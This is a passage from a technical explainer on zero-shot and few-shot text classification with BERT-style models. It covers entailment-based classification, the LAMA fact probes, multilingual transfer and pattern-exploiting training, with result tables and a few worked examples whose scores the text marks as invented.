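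In the contract-review experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, adding labelled contracts helped far more than further pretraining on unlabelled ones. A model does not learn how an annotator will separate two categories by training on more unlabelled text from the field.

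## Classifying with no labelled examples

Ordinary fine-tuning needs labelled examples, but sometimes a developer has only a list of categories. From 2019, researchers handled this case by rewording classification as an entailment problem and giving it to an encoder already trained to judge entailment. This method did much better than guessing on many tasks, but usually much worse than a model fine-tuned on labels for the task.

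### Three meanings of "zero-shot"

Researchers call this zero-shot classification, but they also use the term for easier problems. The blog post *Zero-Shot Learning in Modern NLP* warns readers to check the experimental setting before they compare methods.

"Zero-shot" classification can mean different things. Suppose a newspaper wants to sort its articles into sport, politics and health. The developer may have labelled articles about sport and politics but none about health, and the model must choose among all three. In a harder setting, the developer has no labelled articles for any of the topics, although the model may have learned from other kinds of labelled data. The term can also mean that the developer has labelled articles on all three topics in English, but the newspaper is in Spanish.

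Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, call a setting "label-partially-unseen" if the model trains on labelled examples of some of the categories, and "label-fully-unseen" if it trains on none. They argued that most earlier work had covered only the first setting, and mainly for topics, whereas people can judge whether almost any description fits a text. In cross-lingual transfer, a model trained on labelled examples in one language classifies text in another, such as Spanish, using the same categories. A high score on this task is therefore little evidence that the model could handle a new category.

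A plain BERT classifier fails in the first two settings because it never receives the names of its categories and needs labelled examples to learn each one.

### Turning a label into a sentence

Yin and colleagues solved this by moving the label from the output layer to the input. They fine-tuned BERT-base to read two sentences and decide whether the first entails the second. To classify a text, their program then does the following:

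1. It puts each label into a template, such as "This text is about sports." This sentence is the hypothesis.
2. It gives BERT the text as the first segment and the hypothesis as the second.
3. BERT's output layer computes the probability that the text entails the hypothesis.
4. The program repeats this for every label and picks the one with the highest probability.

If $h(y)$ is the hypothesis for label $y$, and $Y$ is the set of labels, the answer for a text $x$ is

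$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y\in Y}P(\text{entailment}\mid x,h(y))$$

Take the text "The keeper saved two penalties, and the visitors went home with a point." The scores below are invented.

| Hypothesis | Score for "entailed" | Score for "not entailed" | Probability of entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| This text is about sports. | 2.4 | 0.3 | 89% |
| This text is about entertainment. | 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% |
| This text is about politics. | −1.7 | 2.0 | 2% |

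The program outputs "sports". The probabilities add up to 122% because BERT scores each pair separately. Separate scoring is useful when a text can have several labels or none, since the program can accept every hypothesis with a probability above 50%. If the newspaper later wants a weather category, the developer adds the hypothesis "This text is about weather." The output layer still has only two outputs, "entailed" and "not entailed", so its weights stay the same.

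The template also specifies what kind of question the model is answering. For emotions, Yin and colleagues used "This text expresses" followed by the label, and for reports from disaster areas, "The people there need". They wrote a second hypothesis for each label using its definition from the dictionary WordNet, and accepted the label if the text entailed either one. Adding the definitions lowered accuracy on topics. Their best system got 48.4% of topics right with label names alone, 45.7% with both and 26.0% with definitions alone. WordNet defines sport as "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition", which shares few words with a typical question about football.

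### One pass per label

The entailment method is slower than a trained classifier because it needs a separate pass through the network for each label, while a trained classifier scores all its labels in one pass. Banking77, a dataset of messages to a bank's online assistant, has 77 labels for what the customer wants, such as freezing a card. Sorting 10,000 messages takes 10,000 passes with a trained classifier and 770,000 with the entailment method. According to the documentation for MindNLP's *zero_shot_classification*, a tool that runs the method, users can choose the labels at run time, but processing is usually slower.

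In *ZeroBERTo*, Alcoforado, Ferraz and colleagues (2022) sorted Brazilian newspaper articles into 12 categories with an entailment version of XLM-R, the multilingual RoBERTa. They estimated that labelling about 74,000 articles would take 61.5 hours on an older graphics chip, because the model had to process 885,000 pairs of article and category at a quarter of a second each. At the same speed, a classifier that needed one pass per article would finish in about five hours. XLM-R's F1, averaged over the categories in proportion to their size, was only 0.43. The model also had to ignore everything after the first 512 tokens.

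Their own system, ZeroBERTo, first groups the articles by vocabulary and describes each group with a list of typical words. XLM-R then compares the labels with these lists instead of with the articles. In a test on a fifth of the articles, the system formed 213 groups, so XLM-R had about 2,600 pairs to judge instead of 221,000. The total time fell from over 15 hours to 70 minutes, and F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.52. But this worked only for articles that the system had used to form the groups, so ZeroBERTo was suitable for labelling an existing archive but not for sorting new articles. When Alcoforado and colleagues formed the groups from four fifths of the articles and classified the rest, F1 was 0.15, compared with 0.42 for XLM-R alone.

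### Results with no labels seen

Yin and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of label. The topic task has questions from Yahoo Answers in ten categories. The emotion task has tweets, fairy tales and other short texts, with nine emotions and "none" as the labels. The situation task has labels for eleven types of need or problem, such as water supply or crime, plus "none".

One BERT model was trained on MNLI and another on RTE, both entailment tasks from GLUE. A third was trained on FEVER, a task of checking claims against evidence. The ensemble combines the probabilities from all three. None of these models was trained on labelled examples of the three test tasks. The topic scores are accuracy, and the others are F1 weighted by how common each label is.

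| Method | Topic | Emotion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Similarity of averaged word vectors | 35.7 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| Similarity based on Wikipedia articles | 28.6 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| BERT trained on MNLI | 37.9 | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 40.1 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| BERT trained on RTE | 43.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| Ensemble of the three | 45.7 | 25.2 | 38.0 |
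| BERT trained on Wikipedia categories | 52.1 | 21.2 | 27.7 |

Averaging word vectors, a method that predates BERT, came within about two points of the MNLI model on topics and slightly outperformed it on situations. Entailment training helped most with emotions, where the text often contains no word related to the label. For example, the correct label for "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work" is fear. The best emotion score was still only 25.2.

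For the last row, Yin and colleagues trained BERT on 100,000 Wikipedia articles, pairing each article with its real categories as correct examples and with randomly chosen categories as incorrect ones. This model beat the ensemble by 6.4 points on topics. Its training data included no Yahoo questions, but it had been trained to match texts to topics, which is nearly the same task. The ensemble did better on emotions and situations. The score therefore depended heavily on how closely the model's earlier labelled data resembled the new task, even though both models were "zero-shot" in the strictest of the three senses.

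### What labelled examples of other topics were worth

In the easier setting, Yin and colleagues trained on five of the ten Yahoo topics, with 130,000 labelled questions for each, and tested on all ten. They compared a BERT model that had first learned entailment from MNLI with one that had not. Both models read the text and the label together. An ordinary classifier, with one output for each training label, could not have predicted the five new topics.

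On one split, the model without entailment training got 72.6% of questions right on topics it had seen and 44.3% on the others. These figures understate how much the training examples mattered, because they cover different topics. Yin and colleagues also ran the experiment with the two halves swapped, so readers can compare results on the same topics with and without training examples.

| Topics tested | Seen in training | Not seen | Not seen, MNLI training first | Averaged word vectors |
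|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, education, sports, entertainment, politics | 80.6 | 44.3 | 52.1 | 43.3 |
| Society, health, computers, business, family | 72.6 | 34.9 | 45.3 | 28.1 |

For the same five topics, accuracy was 36 to 38 points lower when the model had no labelled examples of them. In the first row, BERT had trained on 650,000 questions about the other topics but scored only a point higher than averaged word vectors on the unseen ones. It had learned to recognise the five topics in its training data, but hardly anything about matching a text to the name of a new topic. Training on MNLI beforehand raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on the unseen topics and lowered it by 2 to 3 points on the seen ones.

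Models in this setting tend to favour the labels they trained on. To correct for this, Yin and colleagues chose a seen label only if its probability was at least 0.05 higher than that of the best unseen one. They tuned this margin on development data that included labelled examples of all ten topics. In *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) object that the development and test data had the same labels, which makes any claim about "unseen" labels unsafe. Tuning a single number probably had only a small effect, but a developer with no examples of the new labels would have had to guess the margin.

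### BART-MNLI and the similarity methods

Most developers came across the entailment method through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes a widely used library for running them. Its ready-made zero-shot classifier used BART-MNLI, a version of Facebook's BART trained on MNLI. BART has 406 million parameters and both an encoder and a decoder. The model's description, Hugging Face's *bart-large-mnli*, credits Yin and colleagues with the method and calls it "surprisingly effective in many cases". A mid-2025 copy of the model's listing, Hugging Face's *facebook/bart-large-mnli*, shows 2.8 million downloads but doesn't give the period.

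A developer could also use an embedding model, a network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The model computes one vector for the text and one for each label, and software picks the label whose vector points in the most similar direction. The label vectors can be stored, so each new text needs only one pass through the network, even with 77 labels. In theory this should be less accurate than the entailment method, because the network can't compare the words of the text directly with those of the label.

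Schopf, Braun and Matthes (2022), in *Evaluating Unsupervised Text Classification*, expected that but found the opposite on three of four topic datasets. SBERT in the table is an embedding model derived from BERT. For the last column, software also found the texts most similar to each label and averaged their vectors to make a new label vector. The scores are the percentage of texts classified correctly.

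| Dataset | BART-MNLI | DeBERTa, entailment | SBERT similarity | SBERT, adjusted label vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online discussion groups (20 topics) | 38.5 | 47.2 | 59.8 | 64.7 |
| AG News (4) | 68.2 | 72.6 | 70.8 | 80.1 |
| Yahoo Answers (10) | 40.2 | 43.1 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| Medical abstracts (5) | 56.9 | 57.3 | 46.3 | 56.5 |

The adjusted version needs a collection of unlabelled texts, and the researchers used the same texts they were testing on. A developer with only one text to classify couldn't do this. Plain SBERT didn't use such a collection, but it still beat BART-MNLI on three datasets and DeBERTa on two. Schopf and colleagues tested only topic classification, which depends mostly on similarity of meaning.

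All these methods were much less accurate than fine-tuning. The RoBERTa model in Valdes Gonzalez's comparison, fine-tuned on 120,000 labelled examples, scored 94.6 on AG News. For a developer with time to label a few thousand articles, BART-MNLI was at best a way to get started.

### Unstable results

Ma and colleagues had more fundamental doubts about the entailment method. They compared five BERT models trained on MNLI with different settings and random seeds, selected for having similar entailment scores. All five scored between 90.0% and 90.8% on MNLI's development data (with two labels instead of three), but their scores ranged from 26.9% to 50.2% on the Yahoo topics and from 50.0% to 77.7% on AG News.

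A developer who relied on the entailment score therefore could not tell a good classifier from a bad one. When Ma and colleagues instead picked runs by their accuracy on labelled examples from one set of Yahoo topics and tested them on the other topics, the range narrowed to between 44.2% and 51.7%. But this requires labelled examples, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

All the entailment scores for topics in Yin and colleagues' table, from 37.9 to 45.7, lie within the range that Ma and colleagues got from MNLI alone, so RTE's apparent advantage on topics could easily be luck. Its advantage on situations is harder to dismiss, because the five MNLI runs scored only 14.5 to 18.7 there, against 37.2 for RTE.

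#### A BERT that had never learned entailment

Ma and colleagues also tried BERT without any fine-tuning. They kept the output layer from next-sentence prediction, BERT's second pretraining task, and used it to score how likely a sentence such as "This text is about sports" was to appear next to the text. When the sentence came before the text, this method got 53.1% of the Yahoo topics right, compared with 49.1% for their best entailment run. It also did better on film-review sentiment, with 79.7% against 67.5%. All the models did badly on emotions and situations.

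This result fits Lan and colleagues' conjecture that BERT could solve next-sentence prediction by recognising topics, a skill that also helps in choosing a topic label. Ma and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning on MNLI may have weakened this ability.

#### Shuffled words

To test how much the models relied on individual words, Ma and colleagues shuffled the words of each input. The MNLI model's accuracy rose by 1.6 points on Yahoo topics and 2.7 on AG News, and fell by 6.4 on sentiment. They conclude that the models may just be using shallow word patterns. Three ways of training a model to rely less on word overlap improved its score on an entailment test designed to catch this shortcut, but did not really improve its classification.

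For topics, the shuffling test is weaker evidence than it seems. A person could also tell that a scrambled match report is about sport, so ignoring word order isn't necessarily a fault. On Yahoo, the model kept the same answer for only 55% of the shuffled questions, so its individual answers were less stable than its average. The criticism is more serious for tasks where word order matters. A model that only matches words could easily get the sentiment wrong in a review that calls a film "not funny, just sad".

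Ma and colleagues doubted that the entailment approach was feasible with the language technology of the time. They recommended drawing on outside knowledge or finding better ways to use pretrained models.

### The 2026 comparison

In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) tested 38 models on 22 English datasets without using any of the datasets' labelled examples for training. Six datasets are about sentiment, eleven about what Aarab classes as topic, three about intent (what the writer wants) and two about emotion. The entailment models included BART-MNLI and versions of BERT, DeBERTa and ModernBERT (a 2024 encoder) that Aarab trained on five entailment datasets instead of one.

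The comparison also covers embedding models, instruction-following models and rerankers. Search engines use rerankers to score how well a document matches a query. Here the query was the text to be classified, and the documents were descriptions of the labels. The figures are macro F1, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Topic | Sentiment | Intent | Emotion | All 22 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
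| BERT-large, untuned | 340 million | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| BERT-large, entailment | 340 million | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| BART-MNLI | 406 million | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, entailment | 304 million | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| GTE-large (embedding) | 434 million | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Nemo (instruction-following) | 12 billion | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
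| Qwen3-Reranker-8B | 8 billion | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

Entailment training raised BERT-large from 0.30 to 0.53, but much of that gain may reflect a poor way of using the untuned model. Aarab compared the untuned model's classification-token vectors for the text and the label, although Devlin and colleagues had warned that this vector means little before fine-tuning. On AG News, the untuned BERT-large got 26% right this way, about the same as guessing, while Ma and colleagues got 78% from an untuned BERT by using its next-sentence output.

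DeBERTa, the best entailment encoder, scored within 0.07 of Mistral-Nemo, a model 40 times its size. Nearly all of that gap comes from six datasets for judging whether a comment is offensive, sexist, obscene and so on. Mistral-Nemo averages 0.85 on those six and DeBERTa 0.62, while on the other 16 they average 0.60 and 0.59. DeBERTa did worst on the sexism dataset, where only 30% of its answers were right. The untuned BERT-large got 91% right there, probably by giving the most common answer almost every time.

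Entailment encoders did poorly with long lists of labels. On the 77 labels of Banking77, BART-MNLI scored 0.28 and the best DeBERTa 0.35, while the best reranker scored 0.69 and the best embedding model 0.71. Mistral-Nemo, an instruction-following model, also scored only 0.35. Aarab gave the instruction-following models all the labels at once, each preceded by a single character, and took the character the model rated most probable as its answer. This needs one pass per text instead of 77, but the model has to match 77 options to their characters, which may have lowered Mistral-Nemo's score.

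The results do not show that encoders are a worse design for this task, because the two highest-scoring models are decoders with 8 and 12 billion parameters, while the largest encoder tested has 560 million. At similar sizes, the differences are small or favour the encoders. A Qwen3 reranker with 600 million parameters scored 0.61, about the same as DeBERTa with half as many parameters, and Gemma 3, an instruction-following model with a billion parameters, scored 0.36. Aarab writes that the performance of entailment encoders levels off as they grow, but the test covers only a narrow range of sizes, and within that range the large versions beat the small ones by an average of 3.5 points.

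Aarab left out models with more than 12 billion parameters because the study focused on fast and cheap classification. The instruction-following models it tested all date from 2024 or 2025, so 0.67 does not show what the best models of late 2026 can do. Some scores may also be too high, because the datasets are public and the answers may have been in the models' pretraining data. Aarab excluded models whose developers listed these datasets as labelled training data, but could not check undocumented sources. The risk is greater for recent models, which were trained on huge amounts of web text, than for BERT, so leaked answers could explain part of the newer models' lead.

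### The same task in a new language

Cross-lingual transfer worked much better. Google's multilingual BERT has the same design as BERT-base and was trained with masked language modelling on Wikipedia in 104 languages, using one shared vocabulary. Its training data did not mark which sentences were translations of each other, yet a developer could fine-tune it on English examples and use it in another language. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, tested this on five tasks covering 39 languages and found it competitive with the best published methods on every task.

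*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) measured the loss of accuracy in finding names in news text, using F1 scores.

| Language of the test | Fine-tuned on English | Fine-tuned on the same language |
|---|---|---|
| German | 69.7 | 82.0 |
| Dutch | 77.4 | 89.9 |
| Spanish | 73.6 | 87.2 |

The loss was 12 to 14 points, which many developers could accept if nobody had labelled data in their language. Names often look the same in these languages, but shared vocabulary doesn't fully explain the result. Pires and colleagues also tested 16 languages, some with different scripts, and multilingual BERT still scored between 40 and 70 when the names shared almost no word pieces. The English BERT scored close to zero across scripts.

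Results varied more when the task was to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. A model fine-tuned on Urdu, which uses Arabic script, labelled 91.1% of words correctly in Hindi, which has a different script but very similar grammar. One fine-tuned on English got 87.1% in Bulgarian but only 49.4% in Japanese. Pires and colleagues suggest that this gap is due to word order, because Japanese puts the verb after the object. Their averages only partly support this. Models fine-tuned on languages with the English order scored 81.6% on others with that order and 66.5% on languages with the Japanese order, but models fine-tuned on languages with the Japanese order scored about 64% on both groups. Most of the languages with the English order are European and related to each other, which could explain much of the difference.

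Pretraining also had to include the language in the script used in the task. On text mixing Hindi and English, a model fine-tuned on the two languages separately got 86.6% of words right when the Hindi was written in its usual script, but 50.4% when it was written in Latin letters.

Pires and colleagues guess that shared pieces of text, such as numbers and web addresses, made the languages' vectors more similar during pretraining. Two years later, *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) still described the mechanism as not fully understood. Developers kept using the model, and *Multilingual BERT language model for medical tasks* (2025) applies it to medical text. The paper distinguishes zero-shot transfer from few-shot transfer, in which the developer adds a few labelled examples in the new language.

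## Fill-in-the-blank prompts for recalling facts and learning from few examples

Ordinary fine-tuning discards the output layer that BERT used to predict hidden words in pretraining. A developer can instead keep that layer and phrase the task as a sentence with a gap. To find out where Dante was born, they write "Dante was born in", add the mask token, and take the word that BERT rates most probable. To classify a review, they add "All in all, it was" and a mask, then check whether "great" or "terrible" is more probable. Researchers used these fill-in-the-blank prompts first to test which facts BERT had learned, and then to train it with a few dozen labelled examples.

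### Recalling facts

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) measured how many facts a model could supply without fine-tuning. Its test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), mostly uses facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For facts about people, places and companies, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template per relation and masked the object. The model ranks the roughly 21,000 words that are in every tested model's vocabulary, and gets a point if the right word comes first.

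Scores in the table are percentages. In the first two rows, the comparison system is a program that extracts facts from text. Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences known to state the right facts, and generous help with matching names. In the last row, the comparison system is DrQA, which searches Wikipedia and picks an answer from the articles it finds.

| Source of the facts | Facts | Always the most common answer | Comparison system | BERT-base | BERT-large |
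|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| T-REx (41 relations from Wikidata) | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet (common sense) | 11,458 | 4.8 | none | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD questions, reworded | 305 | none | 37.5 | 14.1 | 17.4 |

BERT-large came close to the fact extractor on T-REx and beat it on facts about births and deaths, though it got only 1.4% of birth dates right. On T-REx, it did best on one-to-one relations, such as countries and their capitals (74.5%), and much worse on many-to-many relations (24.3%). On the SQuAD questions, DrQA's top answer was right more than twice as often as BERT's. The gap was narrower for the top ten answers, which included the right word for 57.1% of questions with BERT and 63.5% with DrQA, a difference Petroni and colleagues call "remarkably small".

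The wrong answers were usually the right type of thing. When prompted for the developer of the software kit JDK, BERT-large ranked IBM, Intel and Microsoft highest, though the answer is Oracle. Petroni and colleagues warn that even a right answer may come from words that often occur together rather than from anything like understanding. LAMA leaves out every answer longer than one token, such as "New York", because BERT fills each blank with one token.

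#### Changing the wording

BERT scores too low when it handles a template badly, so Petroni and colleagues describe LAMA scores as a lower bound on the facts that can be recalled from a model. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, tried to raise that bound with better templates. They collected phrases that link known subjects and objects in Wikipedia, and paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. BERT ranked Intel above Microsoft after "DirectX is developed by" but ranked Microsoft first after "DirectX is created by".

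Choosing the best single template for each relation raised BERT-large from 32.3% to 39.4% on T-REx, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 43.9%. Just replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a template about sports positions added 23 points. For 56.1% of the facts, at least one template produced the right word, but nobody can tell in advance which one will. Jiang and colleagues chose their templates and weights using a separate set of facts with known answers, nearly 950 per relation on average, so the 39.4% and 43.9% scores depend on labelled data.

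Jiang and colleagues also checked whether BERT was just repeating common answers, such as "French", which makes up more than half of the answers about native languages in T-REx. When they gave each distinct answer equal weight, always giving the most common one scored 2.2%, while BERT-large scored 25.7% with the original templates, so BERT had learned a good deal more than which answers are common. But some facts are easy to guess from the name alone, such as which company makes the Apple Watch, and scores fell sharply when they left those out.

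A developer could also put a relevant passage before the sentence, which significantly raised BERT's scores according to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021). But the model then mostly has to find the answer in the passage, which is closer to extraction than recall.

#### Birds cannot fly

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to the LAMA sentences. They also put a misleading word in front of the sentences. The table shows BERT-large's top answers, with probabilities calculated from the rounded logarithms in the paper.

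| Sentence | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Birds can ___. | fly | 61% |
| Birds cannot ___. | fly | 74% |
| Talk? Birds can ___. | talk | 82% |
| Lexus is owned by ___. | Toyota | 25% |
| Lexus is not owned by ___. | Ferrari | 37% |
| Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___. | Microsoft | 30% |

BERT gave "fly" a higher probability in "Birds cannot ___" than in "Birds can ___". It completed the negated Lexus sentence correctly, but adding "not" left its top answer unchanged for 45% of the sentences in the largest group of T-REx relations. The figure was 89% for a version of ELMo trained on 5.5 billion words.

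To test the effect of misleading words, Kassner and Schütze used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. When they put one of the model's own less likely guesses before each question, it got 60% wrong in the same group of relations, compared with 22% for a random word. It still got 41% wrong when 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know.", separated the misleading word from the question. BERT also made this kind of mistake in a natural sentence with no inserted word, completing "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of" with "Antioch" instead of "Jerusalem".

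To test whether the trouble with negation came from the encoder or its training, Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT-base from scratch on artificial sentences built from 200 subjects and 20 adjectives. Half the sentences were negated. The model filled gaps correctly in 90% of the sentences it had seen but only 20% of the new ones. When they fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it got every new sentence right. Labelling a sentence is easier than choosing an adjective, and the artificial language was very simple. Still, the experiment shows that an encoder can learn to use "not", and suggests that predicting masked words is too weak a training signal for this. Kassner and Schütze suspect that negated sentences are also too rare in ordinary text.

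Models tested on LAMA cannot abstain from answering, and the researchers found no single probability threshold that separated good answers from bad ones. Few developers would want a source of facts with these faults. Fill-in-the-blank prompts were more useful for classification, where the developer chooses the possible answers.

### Pattern-exploiting training

*Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) explains why a few labelled examples are often not enough. If "This was the best pizza I've ever had" has label A and "You can get better sushi for half the price" has label B, the correct label for "Pizza was average. Not worth the price" depends on the task. It is B if the task is to spot complaints about prices, but the two examples fit other tasks equally well. A description of the task would resolve the ambiguity,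 but an ordinary output layer provides no way to include one.

Their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), supplies the description through a pattern and a verbalizer. The pattern turns a text into a sentence with one gap. The verbalizer assigns a word to each label. If $P(x)$ is the text $x$ inside the pattern, $v(l)$ is the word for label $l$, and $M$ is the model's score for a word in the gap, then the probability of the label is

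$$q(l\mid x)=\frac{e^{M(v(l)\mid P(x))}}{\sum_{l'}e^{M(v(l')\mid P(x))}}$$

The sum covers only the verbalizer's words, so other words don't affect the result even if they fit the gap better. Fine-tuning then changes the encoder's weights to make the right word more probable, using the same loss as ordinary classification. Fine-tuning has a much better starting point than usual, because the model has already learned during pretraining when "terrible" or "great" fits.

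Nobody with ten labelled examples can reliably tell which pattern is best, so PET uses several:

1. The developer writes a few patterns and fine-tunes a separate model for each on the labelled examples, usually three times with different random seeds.
2. All the models score a large set of unlabelled texts, and software averages their scores. Patterns that did better on the labelled examples before training can get more weight.
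3. Softmax turns the averages into a probability for every label, and an encoder with an ordinary output layer learns to reproduce these probabilities.

The developer keeps only the last model, which is as fast as any other fine-tuned classifier.

#### One review, two patterns

Yelp restaurant reviews have ratings of one to five stars, which Schick and Schütze represent with the words "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". Given the unlabelled review "The soup was cold and nobody came to take our order.", one of their patterns adds "All in all, it was ___." at the end, and another puts "Just ___!" at the front. The scores below are invented. Suppose that, before training, these patterns got 60% and 40% of the labelled examples right, so their weights in the average are 0.6 and 0.4.

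| Word | Stars | Score, "All in all, it was ___." | Score, "Just ___!" | Weighted average | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terrible | 1 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5.20 | 38% |
| bad | 2 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 4.32 | 24% |
| okay | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.70 | 11% |
| good | 4 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.20 | 14% |
| great | 5 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 3.06 | 13% |

The second model ranks "great" highest, perhaps because people write "Just great!" when they are annoyed, but the average still favors the first model's answer. Schick and Schütze divide the averages by two before applying softmax, which makes the probabilities more even. The final classifier therefore trains on probabilities that favor one star but leave some chance of two, rather than on a single label that might be wrong.

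#### Results with 10 to 1,000 labels

Schick and Schütze compared PET with ordinary fine-tuning, using RoBERTa-large for both. The first row shows the pretrained model's average score across the patterns when it fills in the blank without fine-tuning. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Labelled examples | Method | Yelp (5 ratings) | AG News (4 topics) | Yahoo (10 topics) | MNLI (3 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
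| 0 | Filling the gap | 33.8 | 69.5 | 44.0 | 39.1 |
| 10 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.1 | 25.0 | 10.1 | 34.2 |
| 10 | PET | 52.9 | 87.5 | 63.8 | 41.8 |
| 100 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.0 | 86.0 | 62.9 | 47.9 |
| 100 | PET | 61.9 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| 1,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| 1,000 | PET | 64.8 | 86.9 | 72.7 | 85.3 |

With ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning did no better than guessing. With 1,000, PET's lead had shrunk to 2.2 points or less on every dataset except MNLI. PET's access to unlabelled texts doesn't fully explain its advantage. On Yelp, Schick and Schütze pretrained the ordinary model further on such texts, and PET still did clearly better.

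An iterative version, iPET, repeats the labelling several times. In each round, each model learns from labels produced by a random quarter of the others, and the training set grows fivefold. With no labelled examples, iPET reached 87.5% on AG News and 70.7% on Yahoo. BART-MNLI, the popular entailment model, reached only 68.2% and 40.2%, but it doesn't need a large set of unlabelled texts.

### 32 examples per task

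In May 2020 OpenAI presented its decoder GPT-3 as a way to do new tasks without fine-tuning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 solved examples of each task in its input. A BERT-large fine-tuned on the full training sets, about 125,000 examples in total, scored 69.0. In reply, a few months later, Schick and Schütze's *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (2020) applied PET to ALBERT-xxlarge, an encoder with 223 million parameters, using 32 labelled examples per task and up to 20,000 unlabelled ones.

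| | BERT-large, fine-tuned | GPT-3 | PET | iPET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 340 million | 175 billion | 223 million | 223 million |
| Labelled examples | full training sets | 32 per task | 32 per task | 32 per task |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 77.4 | 76.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| CB (entailment) | 83.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| RTE (entailment) | 71.7 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.8 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 70.6 | 92.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
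| WiC (same sense of a word?) | 69.6 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 64.6 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| MultiRC (checking answers, F1) | 70.0 | 75.4 | 76.6 | 74.1 |
| ReCoRD (missing names, F1) | 72.0 | 91.1 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| SuperGLUE average | 69.0 | 71.8 | 74.0 | 75.4 |

BERT-large was an old baseline by then. RoBERTa had scored 84.6 and T5 89.3 after fine-tuning on the full training sets, so few-shot learning of either kind was still well behind the best fine-tuned models. GPT-3 beat BERT-large on four of the eight tasks, and its lead came mostly from the tasks on cause and effect, pronoun reference and missing names.

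GPT-3 did no better than guessing at whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, even after OpenAI's researchers tried several phrasings. They suggest it is weak at comparing two pieces of text. Reading only from left to right may contribute to this failure but can't fully explain it, because PET also scored about 50% with an encoder that reads both sentences in both directions. BERT-large scored 69.6% with the full training set, so labelled examples seem to matter more on this task.

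PET's two-point lead over GPT-3 is too small to show that PET is better. When Schick and Schütze drew two other sets of 32 examples, PET's average over three of the tasks ranged from 63.2 to 68.0, while GPT-3 averaged 65.4. There is stronger evidence that a far smaller model could do about as well as GPT-3. A version of GPT-3 with 350 million parameters scored 56.2 on the development data, 18 points below PET.

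Parameter counts exaggerate the difference in computation between ALBERT and GPT-3, because ALBERT reuses its layer weights. ALBERT was also an unusually good choice for this job, since RoBERTa-large scored eight points lower on three tasks with the same method. The unlabelled texts are optional. Keeping all the models from the first step and averaging their answers gives slightly better results on those three tasks than using the single final classifier. For BoolQ that means 18 copies of ALBERT, or about 4 billion parameters, which is still a small fraction of GPT-3's size.

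GPT-3 had its own advantage, because for six of the eight tasks the researchers drew a new set of 32 training examples for every test question, and so used many more than 32 over a whole test. Schick and Schütze report that the GPT-3 researchers told them the choice of examples made little difference.

GPT-3 could learn from examples in its input, but ALBERT reads at most 512 tokens, too few for 32 examples. Schick and Schütze instead tried XLNet, which accepts longer inputs. It scored 56.3% on CB with examples in the input and 88.7% with PET. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports a more favourable result for DeBERTa, a masked model, whose SuperGLUE scores improve with the number of examples in its input much as GPT-3's do. The scores fall again from about eight examples on, which the paper attributes mainly to poor handling of inputs over 512 tokens.

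### How many labelled examples a prompt replaces

PET combines prompts with several models and unlabelled text, which makes it hard to tell how much the prompt contributes. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) isolated the prompt's effect by fine-tuning RoBERTa-large in two ways, with an ordinary output layer and with a fill-in-the-blank prompt. They used the low learning rate and long training that Mosbach and colleagues had recommended, so unstable runs should not have put the ordinary version at a disadvantage. They trained each version four times at every training-set size, from 10 examples to the full set, for a total of 1,892 runs.

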